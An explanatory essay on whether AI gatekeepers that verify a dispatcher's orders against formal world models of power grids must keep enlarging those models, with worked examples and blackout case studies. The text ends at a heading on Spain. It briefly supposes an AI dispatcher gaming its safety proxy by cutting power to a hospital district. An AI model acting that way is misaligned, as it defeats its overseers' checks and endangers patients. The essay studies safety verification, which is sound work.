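# World-model boundary creep in AI gatekeepers for interconnected infrastructure

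## What is an AI gatekeeper, and what does its world model do?

An AI gatekeeper is a system that stands between another AI system and the machinery it operates. The gatekeeper passes on an action only if there is evidence, checkable by a simple program, that the action meets a formal safety standard. The idea comes from AI safety research modelled on the aircraft and nuclear power industries, where developers must make a rigorous case for safety before anyone may use their product. Researchers have suggested gatekeepers for electricity grids, telecoms networks, supply chains and clinical trials.

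The evidence always concerns a world model, a mathematical description of the surroundings in which the action takes effect. For a grid, those surroundings include much that lies outside the grid itself. Power stations burn gas that arrives by pipeline, wind farms depend on the weather, control rooms depend on telecoms, and a few very large customers can shift demand on their own. A model of the grid alone may therefore be too small to support the proof. If engineers add the gas network, they may find that it depends on something else again. Boundary creep is this repeated enlargement of the model, with each step justified by a dependence that the previous step exposed. Whether it happens, and whether a gatekeeper's powers spread along with its model, depends a good deal on the gatekeeper's design.

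### Grid basics

A grid's wires store almost no energy, so supply has to match demand from one second to the next. The frequency of the alternating current, nominally 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America, shows whether it does. When demand exceeds supply, the missing energy comes from the rotation of the generators, which slow down, and the frequency falls. When supply exceeds demand, the frequency rises. If the frequency strays far enough, generators disconnect to avoid damage, which can make the imbalance worse. Operators therefore keep reserves to cover the sudden loss of a large power station or cable. These reserves consist of spare capacity in power stations and batteries, or agreements with customers to cut their consumption.

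Dispatch is the choice of which power stations run and how much power each one generates. Human operators oversee it, and the automation around them mostly follows fixed rules, such as switching in backup power when voltage drops. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* puts the cost of cautious balancing in Britain at more than £3 billion a year, which explains some of the interest in giving AI a larger role. According to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* project, the lack of safety guarantees has kept system operators from adopting AI control for small devices at the edge of the grid.

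### One order, from proposal to approval

Suppose that on a winter afternoon an AI dispatcher proposes raising a gas-fired power station's output by 200 megawatts over the next half hour so that a more expensive station can shut down. The steps in this example follow a general scheme. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) set out the scheme, and *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) made it the basis of a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of ambitious research.

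The order reaches the gatekeeper before the power station. The world model uses the order and the current state of the grid (flows on the lines, output of each station, available reserve) to predict what could happen next. A safety specification states formally which outcomes are acceptable and with what probability. Here it might require that the chance of the grid's frequency leaving a safe band during the next hour stay below 2 in 100,000. The verifier then checks whether, according to the world model, the order meets the specification.

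Dalrymple's example specification counts only harm that would not have occurred if the AI had done nothing, so a blackout that was coming anyway would not count against the dispatcher. This is attractive on a grid, where trouble often starts elsewhere. But "doing nothing" is hard to define for a dispatcher, because demand keeps changing and old settings soon stop matching it. The world model also has to predict what would happen both with the dispatcher's order and without it.

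If the verifier succeeds, it produces a certificate, which is evidence that the system meets its specification in the world model. A simple program can check this evidence, even if finding it takes a powerful AI that nobody fully understands. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check a formal proof, so an operator has to trust that code but doesn't have to trust the dispatcher or the AI that searched for the proof.

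A barrier certificate, one of the types that Dalrymple lists, illustrates why checking a certificate is easier than finding one. In its simplest form, without probabilities, it is a function *B* of the grid's state that satisfies three conditions. *B* is zero or less in every state the grid might be in when the order starts, it is above zero in every unsafe state, and it never rises over time under any inputs the model allows. A grid that starts at or below zero can then never reach an unsafe state. Finding a suitable *B* may be very hard, but a checker only has to confirm the three conditions.

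The gatekeeper passes an order to the power station if the order has a valid certificate, and refuses it otherwise. It may refuse a safe order because no proof of safety could be found. Refusing an order can also cause harm. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody can safely switch off the controller of a self-driving car while the car is moving, and much the same is true of a grid. They therefore want a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. Dalrymple's thesis describes a backup policy that gives up some performance in exchange for guarantees that hold in a wider range of situations.

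The formal definition by Dalrymple and colleagues makes plain what a certificate covers. A policy π is the AI's whole rule for choosing actions from what it has observed and done so far. A world model is a function

*m* : *S* × *A* → 𝒫(Δ(*O* × *S*)),

which takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over new observations and new states. The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair (π, *m*), and the verifier computes or estimates that number. The AI system qualifies as "guaranteed safe" if the result falls in a permissible range.

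Strictly, the definition covers the dispatcher's policy and not a single order. Dalrymple allows engineers either to certify a policy before anyone uses it or to build in a verifier fast enough to check decisions as they arise. The second option suits problems where working through every case in advance would take exponential effort, and grid dispatch looks like one of them. Either way, the guarantee is relative to *m*. The proof does not compare *m* with the real grid, so that comparison has to come from auditors, measurements and monitoring.

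### What the model leaves outside

The world model returns a set of distributions rather than a single one because some things are too poorly understood for anyone to give them justified probabilities. A nondeterministic model lists what a system might do without giving probabilities, so the proof must cover every case. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend such models for human behaviour and other highly complex systems, partly because an accurate predictive model of people would probably be impossible to interpret.

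The choice between a probabilistic and a nondeterministic model can change the gatekeeper's decision. In the gas-fired station example, suppose the order carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a frequency breach when pipeline pressure is normal and a 1 in 200 chance when it is low. If the model gives low pressure a probability of 1 in 10,000, the overall risk is about 1.05 in 100,000, which is within the limit of 2 in 100,000, so the order passes. A nondeterministic model includes normal and low pressure as possibilities without assigning them probabilities. The proof must then hold in the worse case, where the risk is 500 in 100,000, so the gatekeeper refuses. Knowing less about the pipeline therefore means refusing an order that may well have been fine. Assigning a probability to low pressure lets the order pass, but if the 1 in 10,000 figure is wrong, the certificate is wrong too.

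The boundary is the line between what the world model represents in detail and what it treats as outside input. In this example, the pipeline lies outside it. The grid's neighbouring systems are those outside the boundary that affect the grid or that the grid affects. Dalrymple and colleagues write that the right level of detail depends on the specification and the use, and they do not ask for a complete model of the world. Their definition does require the model to cover all future effects relevant to the specification. They also let rigour vary within one model, with strong models of the engineered parts and weaker ones of the social parts.

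The proof accounts for whatever stays outside the model through a disturbance set, which contains all the outside inputs that the proof must allow for. A grid's disturbance set might contain every level of wind output from zero to the forecast maximum, the loss of any one generator, and any gas pressure above a stated minimum. A wide set makes the gatekeeper refuse more orders, as the pipeline example showed. A narrow set lets more orders through, but the certificates guarantee nothing once events fall outside the set.

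Monitoring during operation gives some protection here. Both Dalrymple's thesis and the paper propose checking incoming data against the model's assumptions, so that a pressure reading below the stated minimum would trigger the backup. This works if somebody measures the pressure, the reading arrives, and there is enough time left to act. The last condition is hard to meet on a grid, where a large loss of supply moves the frequency within seconds.

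Small errors in the model also add up. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe over *n* steps should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one step every five minutes, a year has 105,120 steps, so the bound for a model that fails at most once in a million steps is about 90%. This is only a lower bound, and many modelling errors would do no harm. Still, a one-in-a-million error rate would be very hard to achieve in a model of gas supply or consumer behaviour, and even that rate gives a rather weak guarantee over a year. Shorter horizons help, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a system might operate for a fixed period and then stop, or move to a safe mode, unless it passes verification again.

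They address the broader objection that the world may be too complex to model well enough. They reply that a model can represent its own uncertainty, and that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. They also argue that if an AI could reliably carry out elaborate dangerous plans, the world would have to be predictable enough to model. This last argument applies better to a scheming superintelligence than to a power grid, because a dispatcher can cause a blackout through ignorance of the gas network, and that wouldn't show that anyone could have modelled the network accurately.

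### Five degrees of authority

A gatekeeper's authority is what it is allowed to do about a system. Dalrymple and colleagues do not divide authority into levels. Their design requires only that the verifier approve an AI's output before it can affect the world. A finer scale is useful when we also consider neighbouring systems, as in the example of the pipeline company.

| Degree | What the gatekeeper may do | With a gas pipeline |
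|---|---|---|
| Observe | Receive data | Read the pressure at the power station's inlet |
| Advise | Recommend something that the other side may ignore | Suggest a different week for maintenance |
| Refuse | Block an action | Stop the company from closing a section of pipe |
| Impose requirements | Set a condition and leave the means to the other side | Demand a minimum pressure on winter evenings |
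| Command | Order a particular action | Start a particular compressor |

A gatekeeper can have different degrees of control over different systems. In the plain design, it can refuse the dispatcher's orders, but it has no power over the pipeline and sees only the data the pipeline company agrees to share. The backup controller complicates this slightly, because when it takes over from the dispatcher it commands power stations, though only for a few minutes and only within the grid.

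### From grid balancing to cybersecurity

Dalrymple and colleagues say the separation of world model, specification and verification arguably dates back to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's General Problem Solver of 1961. The gatekeeper in its present form dates from 2024. ARIA published the first version of Dalrymple's thesis in February, and the paper followed in May, with seventeen authors including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The Next Web (2024) reported in April that ARIA would put £59 million into the programme.

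Dalrymple's thesis named electricity grid balancing as a possible early demonstration and listed real-time power dispatch among the applications under study. These fit his preference for problems that science already understood in principle, where the difficulty was mostly the number of parts involved and lack of trust was holding automation back. From the start, he also wanted the programme's models to connect across fields. He gave the example of a lockdown in an epidemic model changing demand on a power grid.

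The plan has since changed a good deal. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, a November 2025 interview published by ARIA, Dalrymple said the agency had stopped choosing a team for specialised machine-learning work because general AI models were improving so fast that many of the abilities the team would have built seemed likely to arrive anyway. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for internet connections, including those that power grids and water systems use. The plan still involved the grid, but now as something to protect from intruders.

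ARIA later dropped a planned second round of funding for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical processes, while letting the first-round projects run to completion. The agency says on its programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, that AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not become openly available. ARIA is now backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Ammann's new programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), makes cybersecurity the initial focus and moves £18 million from machine learning to tools for modelling and proof. It also says that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow "has become less likely", and turns to strengthening society's resilience instead. It still lists energy dispatch as an example application. The programme ends in late 2027.

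ARIA does not say that it changed direction because a grid proved too entangled to model, so the change is poor evidence for or against boundary creep. As a result of the change, the programme best placed to test for boundary creep on a real grid has put most of its effort into software, where the surroundings that a proof must describe are usually smaller.

Proof-writing has advanced quickly. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Ammann notes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them. Trust in a grid gatekeeper therefore comes to depend on its world model.

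Probably no gatekeeper of this kind runs a live grid yet. This is inferred from a lack of public reports, which is weak evidence because utilities have little reason to publicise what runs in their control rooms. The press does report AI in other roles. *China leverages AI to accelerate power sector's intelligent transformation* (Wang, 2026) reports that a Chinese hydropower company launched an AI operating model in July 2026 for a 10-gigawatt base of hydro, wind and solar power in Sichuan. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) describes US Department of Energy funding for tools that support grid operators in real time. American utilities use AI to forecast demand and prioritise maintenance, but *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) reports that outputs nobody can audit are limiting wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not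 reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. A certificate would fill part of that gap by recording that an order met the specification, though not why the dispatcher chose it.

Boundary creep raises two questions that call for different kinds of evidence. The first is whether the world model has to grow to include the gas network, the telecoms network and whatever those depend on before proofs about the grid stop failing or turning out wrong. Engineering and mathematics can do much to settle this. The second is whether authority grows with the model, which depends on law, contracts and institutional habits. A gatekeeper could model the weather very well without having any power over it, and a grid company could hold a contract that obliges a pipeline operator to maintain a minimum pressure, even if it had no model of the pipeline.

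## Why is a model of the grid alone not enough?

Events outside a grid can cause a blackout inside it, so a proof that an order is safe has to allow for those events somehow. Boundary creep is the stronger claim that allowing for them keeps forcing engineers to enlarge the world model. Nobody seems to have published the whole argument for this claim, but most of the pieces exist in work on AI safety and program verification.

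1. A certificate protects the grid only if the world model covers every future effect that matters to the safety specification.
2. Some of those effects start in neighbouring systems, such as the gas network.
3. If the model leaves a neighbour out, the proof has to allow for everything that neighbour might do to the grid.
4. For some neighbours, allowing for that much means refusing orders that the grid needs.
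5. Engineers will respond by modelling the neighbour, rather than living with the refusals or paying for more reserve.
6. The neighbour depends on further systems, and some of these raise the same difficulty again.

If all six premises hold, the model's boundary moves outward, and it keeps moving as long as the sixth premise is true of each new neighbouring system.

### Relevant effects without a complete model

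The first premise comes from the third of Dalrymple and colleagues' three criteria for a guaranteed safe AI system. This criterion requires the world model to cover "all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment" that bear on the specification. Because this includes the environment, a gatekeeper that predicted the results of the dispatcher's order but ignored a compressor failing at the other end of a pipeline would not meet the criterion. Dalrymple and colleagues do not, however, ask for a complete model.

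The two positions are compatible, since a model can cover an effect without predicting it exactly. The criterion calls for conservative overapproximation where feasible, meaning a description that includes everything the real system could do and probably a good deal that it couldn't. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) gives the example of a model that only places a temperature somewhere below 50 degrees. This is imprecise, but a proof can rely on it as long as it is true. In Ammann's terms, the model needs to be sound (everything in the model is true) but not complete (everything true is in the model).

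So the third criterion doesn't by itself require the model to extend beyond the grid. A grid model without the gas network can satisfy it, provided the model allows for every gas supply that the power stations might receive, including none. Dalrymple's thesis also leaves the extent of the model open. Under it, the gatekeeper must fully understand the consequences of an AI agent's actions, but the model need only cover the "task-relevant aspects" of the world. On a grid, engineers may not know which aspects are relevant until they have modelled some of them.

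In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) objects that this design only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the real world closely enough. For a grid, much of that work is showing that the disturbance set is wide enough.

### What the proof has to cover

A simple way to write the grid is

next state = *f*(state, action, disturbance).

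The action is the dispatcher's order, and the disturbance is whatever reaches the grid from outside, such as a change in gas supply. If *D* is the disturbance set, the gatekeeper may approve action *a* in state *x* only if

*f*(*x*, *a*, *d*) is safe for every *d* in *D*.

Over several steps, the same must hold for every sequence of disturbances. If the specification tolerates a small probability of failure, that probability must stay under the limit whichever disturbance occurs.

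Because the order must be safe for every *d* in *D*, the proof holds whatever causes the disturbance. If *D* includes a total loss of gas, the proof covers that loss whether it comes from a frozen valve, a strike or a voltage dip caused by the dispatcher's own order. A wide enough *D* therefore covers even feedback from the grid to the gas network and back, without a model of the gas network.

Suppose engineers do add a gas model. The gas supply stops being a free input and becomes

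gas supply = *g*(gas network's state, gas network's disturbance).

The proof now has to cover only supplies that the gas network can produce, so more orders may pass. But it must also hold for every value of a new free input, the gas network's disturbance. The engineers have replaced one unknown with another that lies further out, which helps if the new one is easier to put limits on but makes things worse if they underestimate it.

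### Six power stations and three compressors

Suppose a grid has six gas-fired power stations of 400 megawatts each and a reserve of 1,000 megawatts. On a cold evening, the AI dispatcher proposes running all six at full output. For simplicity, assume the gatekeeper approves an order if the reserve covers the largest sudden loss possible in its model.

Without a gas model, nothing rules out all six stations losing their gas together. The grid would lose 2,400 megawatts, so the gatekeeper refuses.

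Engineers then model the gas network and find that three compressors, which keep up the pressure in the pipeline, serve two stations each. If one compressor stops, the grid loses 800 megawatts, which the reserve covers. Two compressors stopping in the same hour looks too unlikely to matter. Dalrymple and colleagues mention the standard calculation that if two redundant parts fail independently, each at a rate of at most 1/*n*, they fail together at a rate of at most 1/*n*². If each compressor fails about once in 10,000 hours, any given pair should fail together in about 1 hour in 100 million. That is far below a limit of, say, 2 in 100,000 per hour, so the gatekeeper approves.

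But two of the compressors draw their electricity from one substation. If it fails, four stations lose their gas and the grid loses 1,600 megawatts. If the substation fails once in 20,000 hours, the chance of losing both compressors in a given hour is at least 5 in 100,000, which is over the limit and about 5,000 times the figure obtained by multiplying their individual failure rates. This is a common-cause failure, in which several failures have one origin. The compressors' individual records would not reveal it, because each compressor fails about once in 10,000 hours whether half of those failures come from a shared substation or none do.

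| What the model includes | Largest loss at full output | Decision | Most gas-fired power the gatekeeper would allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid only | 2,400 MW | Refuse | 1,000 MW |
| Grid and compressors | 800 MW | Approve | 2,400 MW |
| Grid, compressors and their power supply | 1,600 MW | Refuse | 1,800 MW |

The last column shows how much the gatekeeper can let the stations generate under each model. With no gas model, it could let them generate 1,000 megawatts in total, because a station cannot lose more than it generates. Once the model includes the substation, the four stations that depend on it can generate 1,000 megawatts and the other two can generate 800.

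The gatekeeper with the compressor model is the dangerous one. Everything the engineers added was accurate, yet the result was a valid certificate for an order that a single substation failure could turn into a blackout. Dalrymple describes the typical certificate as a conditional statement that if some precondition holds now, the probability of some later outcome lies within certain bounds. Here the precondition was that compressors fail independently. The proof assumed this without establishing it, and nobody had needed the assumption before the model included compressors.

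The grid model had always included the substation as a point where customers draw power, but it didn't record that two of those customers were gas compressors. The grid therefore depends on gas supplied by compressors that depend on the grid, and a dispatcher's order that overloads the substation could cut off the gas on which the order relies. The engineers now have reason to ask what else the compressors share, perhaps a telecoms link or a supplier of control software.

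### Assuming the worst or modelling more

At each step the engineers could either assume the worst about whatever lay outside the model, which is safe but requires more reserve, or model more of it. To run all six stations, they would need another 1,400 megawatts of reserve with the grid-only model, but only 600 with the substation included. Assuming the worst also stops being safe if the grid has no other way to meet demand. If the city needs all 2,400 megawatts that evening, a refusal means cutting off some customers.

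The most extreme option on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale of world models, and the one that would give the most safety if it worked, is to have no world model and use a specification that must hold in every possible world. This might suit some narrow properties of software. On a grid, a gatekeeper using it would block every action, since there is always a possible world in which every power station fails at once.

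Program verifiers face the same choice and have partly automated it. *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (Rümmer, 2026) describes counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, in which the verifier starts with a small, crude model that permits everything the program can do and much that it can't. If this model cannot fail, neither can the program. Otherwise, the verifier checks whether the program could fail in the same way. If it couldn't, the failure is "spurious", and the verifier adds enough detail to the model to exclude it and tries again.

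This process can stop after very few additions. Een, Mishchenko and Amla (2010), in *A Single-Instance Incremental SAT Formulation of Proof- and Counterexample-Based Abstraction*, applied a version of the method to chip designs. Their tool began by treating each of a chip's memory elements as an outside input that could take any value, much like the widest possible disturbance set. When this allowed a failure, the tool set each left-out element in turn to "unknown" and checked whether the unknown value spread to the signal that marks a failure. If it did, the tool added that element to the model. After ruling out failures up to a given number of time steps, the tool removed any element that the proof hadn't used, so the boundary could move inward too. The tool needed 3 of 40,849 elements in one design and 136 of 1,379 in another.

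Een and colleagues picked designs for which they expected the method to work well, so these figures are probably better than typical. More seriously, chip designers have the complete design, so they can check whether a failure is spurious and know when there is nothing left to add. Nobody has a complete description of a grid's surroundings. In the invented example, the engineers had good reason to dismiss the simultaneous failure of all six stations, but they also dismissed the failure of four, which was real.

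Once refinement has uncovered a real failure, more modelling won't help. The engineers have to buy reserve, run the stations at lower output or connect one of the compressors to a different substation. Rewiring changes the system to make the proof easier. A commenter on Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues more generally that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems that are easy to verify. Most of a grid was built without verification in mind, and the commenter concedes that such older systems are likely to be vulnerable for some time.

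A measurement can sometimes replace a larger model. *SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) simulated software agents that act on records which may be outdated or corrupted. A controller lists the possible worlds that fit the evidence and permits an action only if it is safe in all of them. When the controller could only approve or fall back, the agents completed 44.7% of their tasks. Letting it make one well-chosen check first raised this to 95.1%, while the rate of unsafe actions stayed at about 2.6%. A second check raised completion to 97.4%, and further checks added nothing. The simulation was an easy case, with three to six possible worlds at a time and checks that were always correct. A gatekeeper for the grid could, for example, ask the gas company which substation feeds each compressor. Such a check works well for wiring, which rarely changes, but a compressor that is running now may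 not be running in half an hour.

Akewar and Ranjan also argue that a model needs only the distinctions that change whether an action is safe. Applied to the six stations, this would reduce the gas network to a short list of which stations share a compressor and which compressors share a power supply. The model would extend far beyond the grid but include little detail there. It is hard to know whether such a list is complete. When they left the true world off the controller's list of possible worlds in about 10% of cases, unsafe actions rose from 2.6% to 10.1%, and the controller did not fall back more often because it had no way to detect the omission.

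### Systems that a grid failure would harm

The gas network is in the model because it can affect the grid. Hospitals, water pumps and railway signals might be included because a grid failure would harm them or the people who depend on them. Whether the model must include them depends on the specification. If the specification only requires the grid's frequency to stay within a safe band, the model can ignore what a blackout would do to a hospital. But Dalrymple's example specification is about people being injured. Checking it requires a model that connects a loss of power to an injury, so the model has to include the hospital's backup generators, their fuel and the number of patients on ventilators.

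Dalrymple and colleagues see a similar problem with chatbots. A robust definition of harmful advice would require a very detailed world model, because whether advice does harm depends on many different facts. They also warn that a simple proxy for harm may track real harm well under normal conditions but stop doing so once a capable AI optimises for it. For instance, a dispatcher could keep the frequency within its band by cutting off power to a district that contains a hospital.

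Engineers can also assume the worst about these systems, for example by counting any interruption to a hospital's power supply as harm, regardless of its generators. Dalrymple and colleagues call such a specification conservative, because meeting it is sufficient but not necessary for safety. The model then doesn't have to include the inside of the hospital, but the gatekeeper refuses some orders that would have interrupted the supply for a minute and hurt nobody. Another way to keep the list of systems short is to limit the specification to harm that the dispatcher itself causes.

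Gas compressors belong in the model because a grid failure can stop them, and when they stop, the grid loses power stations. They belong there even if the specification covers only frequency, because the substation can still affect frequency through the compressors.

### Which premises need evidence

Logic alone supports premises 1 and 3. If a model omits a relevant effect, a proof about the model can't rule that effect out, and "for every *d* in *D*" means allowing for everything an unmodelled neighbour might do. Logic also supports part of premise 6, since any model smaller than the whole world has outside inputs.

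The other claims need evidence, which is easy to find for premise 2 because gas shortages have contributed to real blackouts. Premise 4, that worst-case assumptions would block orders the grid needs, is harder to assess. It depends on the size of the possible losses and the price of reserve, so it may be true of the gas network and false of some other neighbour. Advocates and critics of the gatekeeper design also disagree sharply about whether conservative models can be useful. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that sound overapproximations can be both feasible and useful. Ammann accepts that conservative models rule out some useful actions, but thinks the approach suits fields with solid science and little chaotic behaviour, and names electrical grids as a good fit. The invented grid gives Ammann some support, because 1,000 megawatts could safely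 run even with no information about the gas network. Grid data would be needed to tell whether a real city could manage on what a worst-case gatekeeper allows.

Premise 5 is a prediction about how engineers will respond to a refusal. They could buy reserve, rewire a compressor or get the gas company to guarantee a minimum pressure, all without moving the boundary. Their choice will depend partly on cost. Ammann expects AI to make detailed world models much faster to build. If that happens while reserve stays expensive, modelling will become the natural response to a refusal, making boundary creep more likely.

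The rest of premise 6, that the difficulty keeps coming back, is the most uncertain part of the argument. Engineers can stop extending the model at any dependence whose worst failure the reserve can absorb. In the invented grid, a telecoms link that could stop only one compressor would not need to be modelled, because the reserve can cover the loss of 800 megawatts. A link that could stop all three would require either a model or more reserve. How soon engineers can stop extending the model therefore depends on how many power stations a single distant failure can disable.

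## What have blackouts shown about dependence on other systems?

Official investigations of large blackouts record how failures spread between a grid and the systems around it. Those systems played a large part in the 2021 blackout in Texas, a smaller part in the 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada, and almost none in the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. For a gatekeeper, it matters where the missing information was in each case, and whether knowing it would have changed a decision while there was still time to act.

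### Cold, gas and power in Texas

On the evening of 14 February 2021, as an arctic front moved in, demand on the Texas grid reached a winter record of 69,871 megawatts. Power stations then began to fail faster than operators could replace their output. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), an investigation by FERC, the US federal energy regulator, and NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, gives an almost minute-by-minute account of the next few hours. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, first called on customers who had agreed to reduce their consumption. At 1:20 a.m. it began ordering local companies to disconnect customers who had made no such agreement.

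| Time, 15 February | Frequency (normally 60 Hz) | Total cuts ordered |
|---|---|---|
| 1:20 a.m. | 59.944 Hz | 1,000 MW |
| 1:45 a.m. | 59.820 Hz | 2,000 MW |
| 1:50 a.m. | 59.496 Hz | 5,000 MW |
| 1:55 a.m. | 59.306 Hz | 8,500 MW |
| 2:00 a.m. | Above 60 Hz by 2:02 | 10,500 MW |

Many Texas power stations disconnect if the grid's frequency stays below 59.4 hertz for nine minutes. During the blackout, it stayed below that level for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. Had it stayed there for nine minutes, the grid would have lost about 17,000 megawatts more generation and might have shut down completely. ERCOT, the grid operator, later cut as much as 20,000 megawatts of demand. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some of them for four days, and at least 210 people died, most from causes connected to the outages.

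A wider model would have been more relevant to deciding how much generation to count on in the days before the blackouts, and whom to disconnect. It would not have changed the decision to cut demand that night, because by then ERCOT had no other option left.

The cold itself was expected, and ERCOT's meteorologist began warning colleagues about it on 28 January. ERCOT's forecast of peak demand for 15 February was about 9% too low five days ahead and almost exactly right one day ahead. Its seasonal forecasts were much worse. Even the one for an extreme winter was 14.3% too low, partly because it drew on many mild years in which few Texans had needed to run their electric heaters at full power.

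The operators lacked a realistic picture of how the grid's own power stations behave in the cold. Across Texas and the other affected states, freezing caused 44.2% of the outages, reductions in output and failed starts. Of the outages due to freezing, 81% happened at temperatures above the minimum the owner said the unit was designed for. Even a perfect model of the atmosphere, combined with the owners' figures, would have predicted that most of those units would keep running.

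Problems with gas supply caused another 27.3% of the failures, as production in Texas fell to a low of 70.1% below the January average. Winter assessments had assumed that gas-fired stations could run at full output even where their contracts let suppliers interrupt the gas. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid across much of the central United States, expected 29,965 megawatts of gas-fired capacity that winter. At the worst point, fuel problems made more than 15,000 megawatts of it unavailable. Nobody had noticed that four stations shared a substation in the previous section's invented grid, but here everybody knew that hundreds of units shared a gas supply. The capacity figures still left out that dependence.

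A gas model would have helped with those figures, and so would reading the contracts. Only 29% of the gas-fired units with fuel-related outages had firm agreements for both the gas and its transport. Firm contracts did not guarantee that a station stayed online, but many pipeline companies said they had met all their firm commitments. An operator who refused to count interruptible gas during a cold spell would have had a far more cautious estimate, even without a model of the gas network.

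### How much the cuts worsened the gas shortage

The cuts also reached gas wells and processing plants, which need electricity. Most of those that FERC and NERC surveyed were not on the lists of customers exempt from the cuts. ERCOT decides how much demand to cut, and local companies choose which circuits to switch off. ERCOT did not anticipate that its orders would cut power to facilities that supplied gas to power stations on its grid.

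An investigation of a 2011 cold spell had already found that deliberate power cuts were one of three main causes of lost gas production, along with frozen wells and icy roads. It recommended that grid companies review which gas facilities were critical. Ten years later, the dependence was documented but still not reflected in most lists of critical facilities. This suggests that exposing a dependence may not be enough to bring it into a model.

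The size of the effect is uncertain, but several figures suggest it was the smaller part of the disaster. Of the gas-fired units with fuel problems, 60% had already failed or lost output by 14 February, before ERCOT disconnected anyone. FERC and NERC attribute 23.5% of the decline in gas production over the whole event to loss of power, or 21.5% by another of their figures, and that share includes outages from power lines brought down by the storm. The share was already 18.1% in the 24 hours from 9 a.m. on 14 February, about two-thirds of which came before the first cuts, and it was 21.6% on the worst day for gas production. So even if the local companies had spared every gas facility, they would have saved less than a quarter of the lost production, and perhaps much less.

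Still, a better list of gas facilities would have changed decisions about which customers to disconnect, in time to matter. Two companies in the Southwest Power Pool's area contacted gas operators during the storm, and either left them connected or confirmed that they had their own generators. This resembles the well-chosen check in Akewar and Ranjan's simulation, where asking one question gave most of the benefit of a larger model. But protecting a long list of gas facilities would have made it harder to rotate the cuts among the remaining customers, which local companies already struggled to do. ERCOT's rules exempted a quarter of demand from these cuts by reserving it for automatic disconnection in an emergency, and hospitals and police stations were also exempt.

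Imports from neighboring grids also mattered. The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which covers much of Louisiana, brought in nearly 13,000 megawatts from the east at the peak, while ERCOT's links could carry only slightly more than 1,000. But when MISO had to relieve its own overloaded lines, it curtailed power on its way to the Southwest Power Pool, which then disconnected up to 2,718 megawatts of demand. A neighboring grid can supply help and then withdraw it when it is most needed, for reasons that make sense only to its own operators.

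### What the control rooms missed in 2003

The blackout of 14 August 2003 began a few minutes after 4 p.m. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003) estimates that it affected 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand across eight US states and Ontario. Some parts of the United States had no power for two days.

The trouble had started hours earlier in Ohio, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). At 2:14 p.m., the alarm software failed at FirstEnergy, the utility that served Cleveland and Akron, and its operators did not realise this for more than an hour. Between 3:05 and 3:41, three high-voltage lines sagged into overgrown trees and disconnected. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. At 4:05:57, another major line disconnected under the extra load, and the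 failure spread out of Ohio within minutes.

Nearly all of these causes lay inside the grid, and knowing more about gas or telecoms would not have kept the trees trimmed. The alarm failure points to a different risk for gatekeepers, because a proof starts from an assumed state of the grid. If the gatekeeper's data show a line carrying power when it has disconnected, the gatekeeper will certify orders for the wrong grid state, even with a perfect model. A gatekeeper that read the line's status directly might have done better than people waiting for an alarm, but only if its own data had kept arriving.

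MISO, then the Midwest Independent System Operator, was responsible for overseeing reliability in FirstEnergy's area, but its state estimator lacked an important fact about an adjoining area. A state estimator is a program that reconciles many meter readings into one consistent picture of the flows. MISO's did not work properly for most of that afternoon, partly because an analyst fixed an earlier fault and forgot to switch the automatic runs back on. The other cause was in the adjoining area, which MISO did not oversee. A Dayton Power and Light line there disconnected at 2:02 p.m., but the program continued to treat it as in service, so the readings no longer fitted. MISO got the estimator fully working again at 4:04, about two minutes before the failure began to spread.

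MISO's model already included the Dayton line, but it had no live signal showing whether the line was on or off. Engineers had extended the model beyond the equipment for which it had live data, which added a possible source of error. The remedy required only the lowest degree of authority over the neighbour, permission to observe, and only for one piece of equipment.

With a working estimator, MISO could probably have seen soon after 3:05 that northern Ohio could not safely lose another line. The task force calculated that disconnecting 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron before the line loss at 4:05:57 would have prevented the spread, so there was most of an hour in which better information could have changed the outcome. It is less clear that anyone would have ordered such a large cut based on a computer's warning, on a summer afternoon when customers still had power.

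The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force sorted the causes of the 2003 blackout into four groups: poor understanding of the system, poor awareness of its current state, poor tree trimming, and poor diagnostic support from the organisations overseeing reliability. Only the last group mainly concerns what one organisation should have seen on another's grid. That group gives some support to premise 2, that relevant effects start in neighbouring systems, but the blackout is better evidence for checking the model one already has.

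### Too much voltage in Spain

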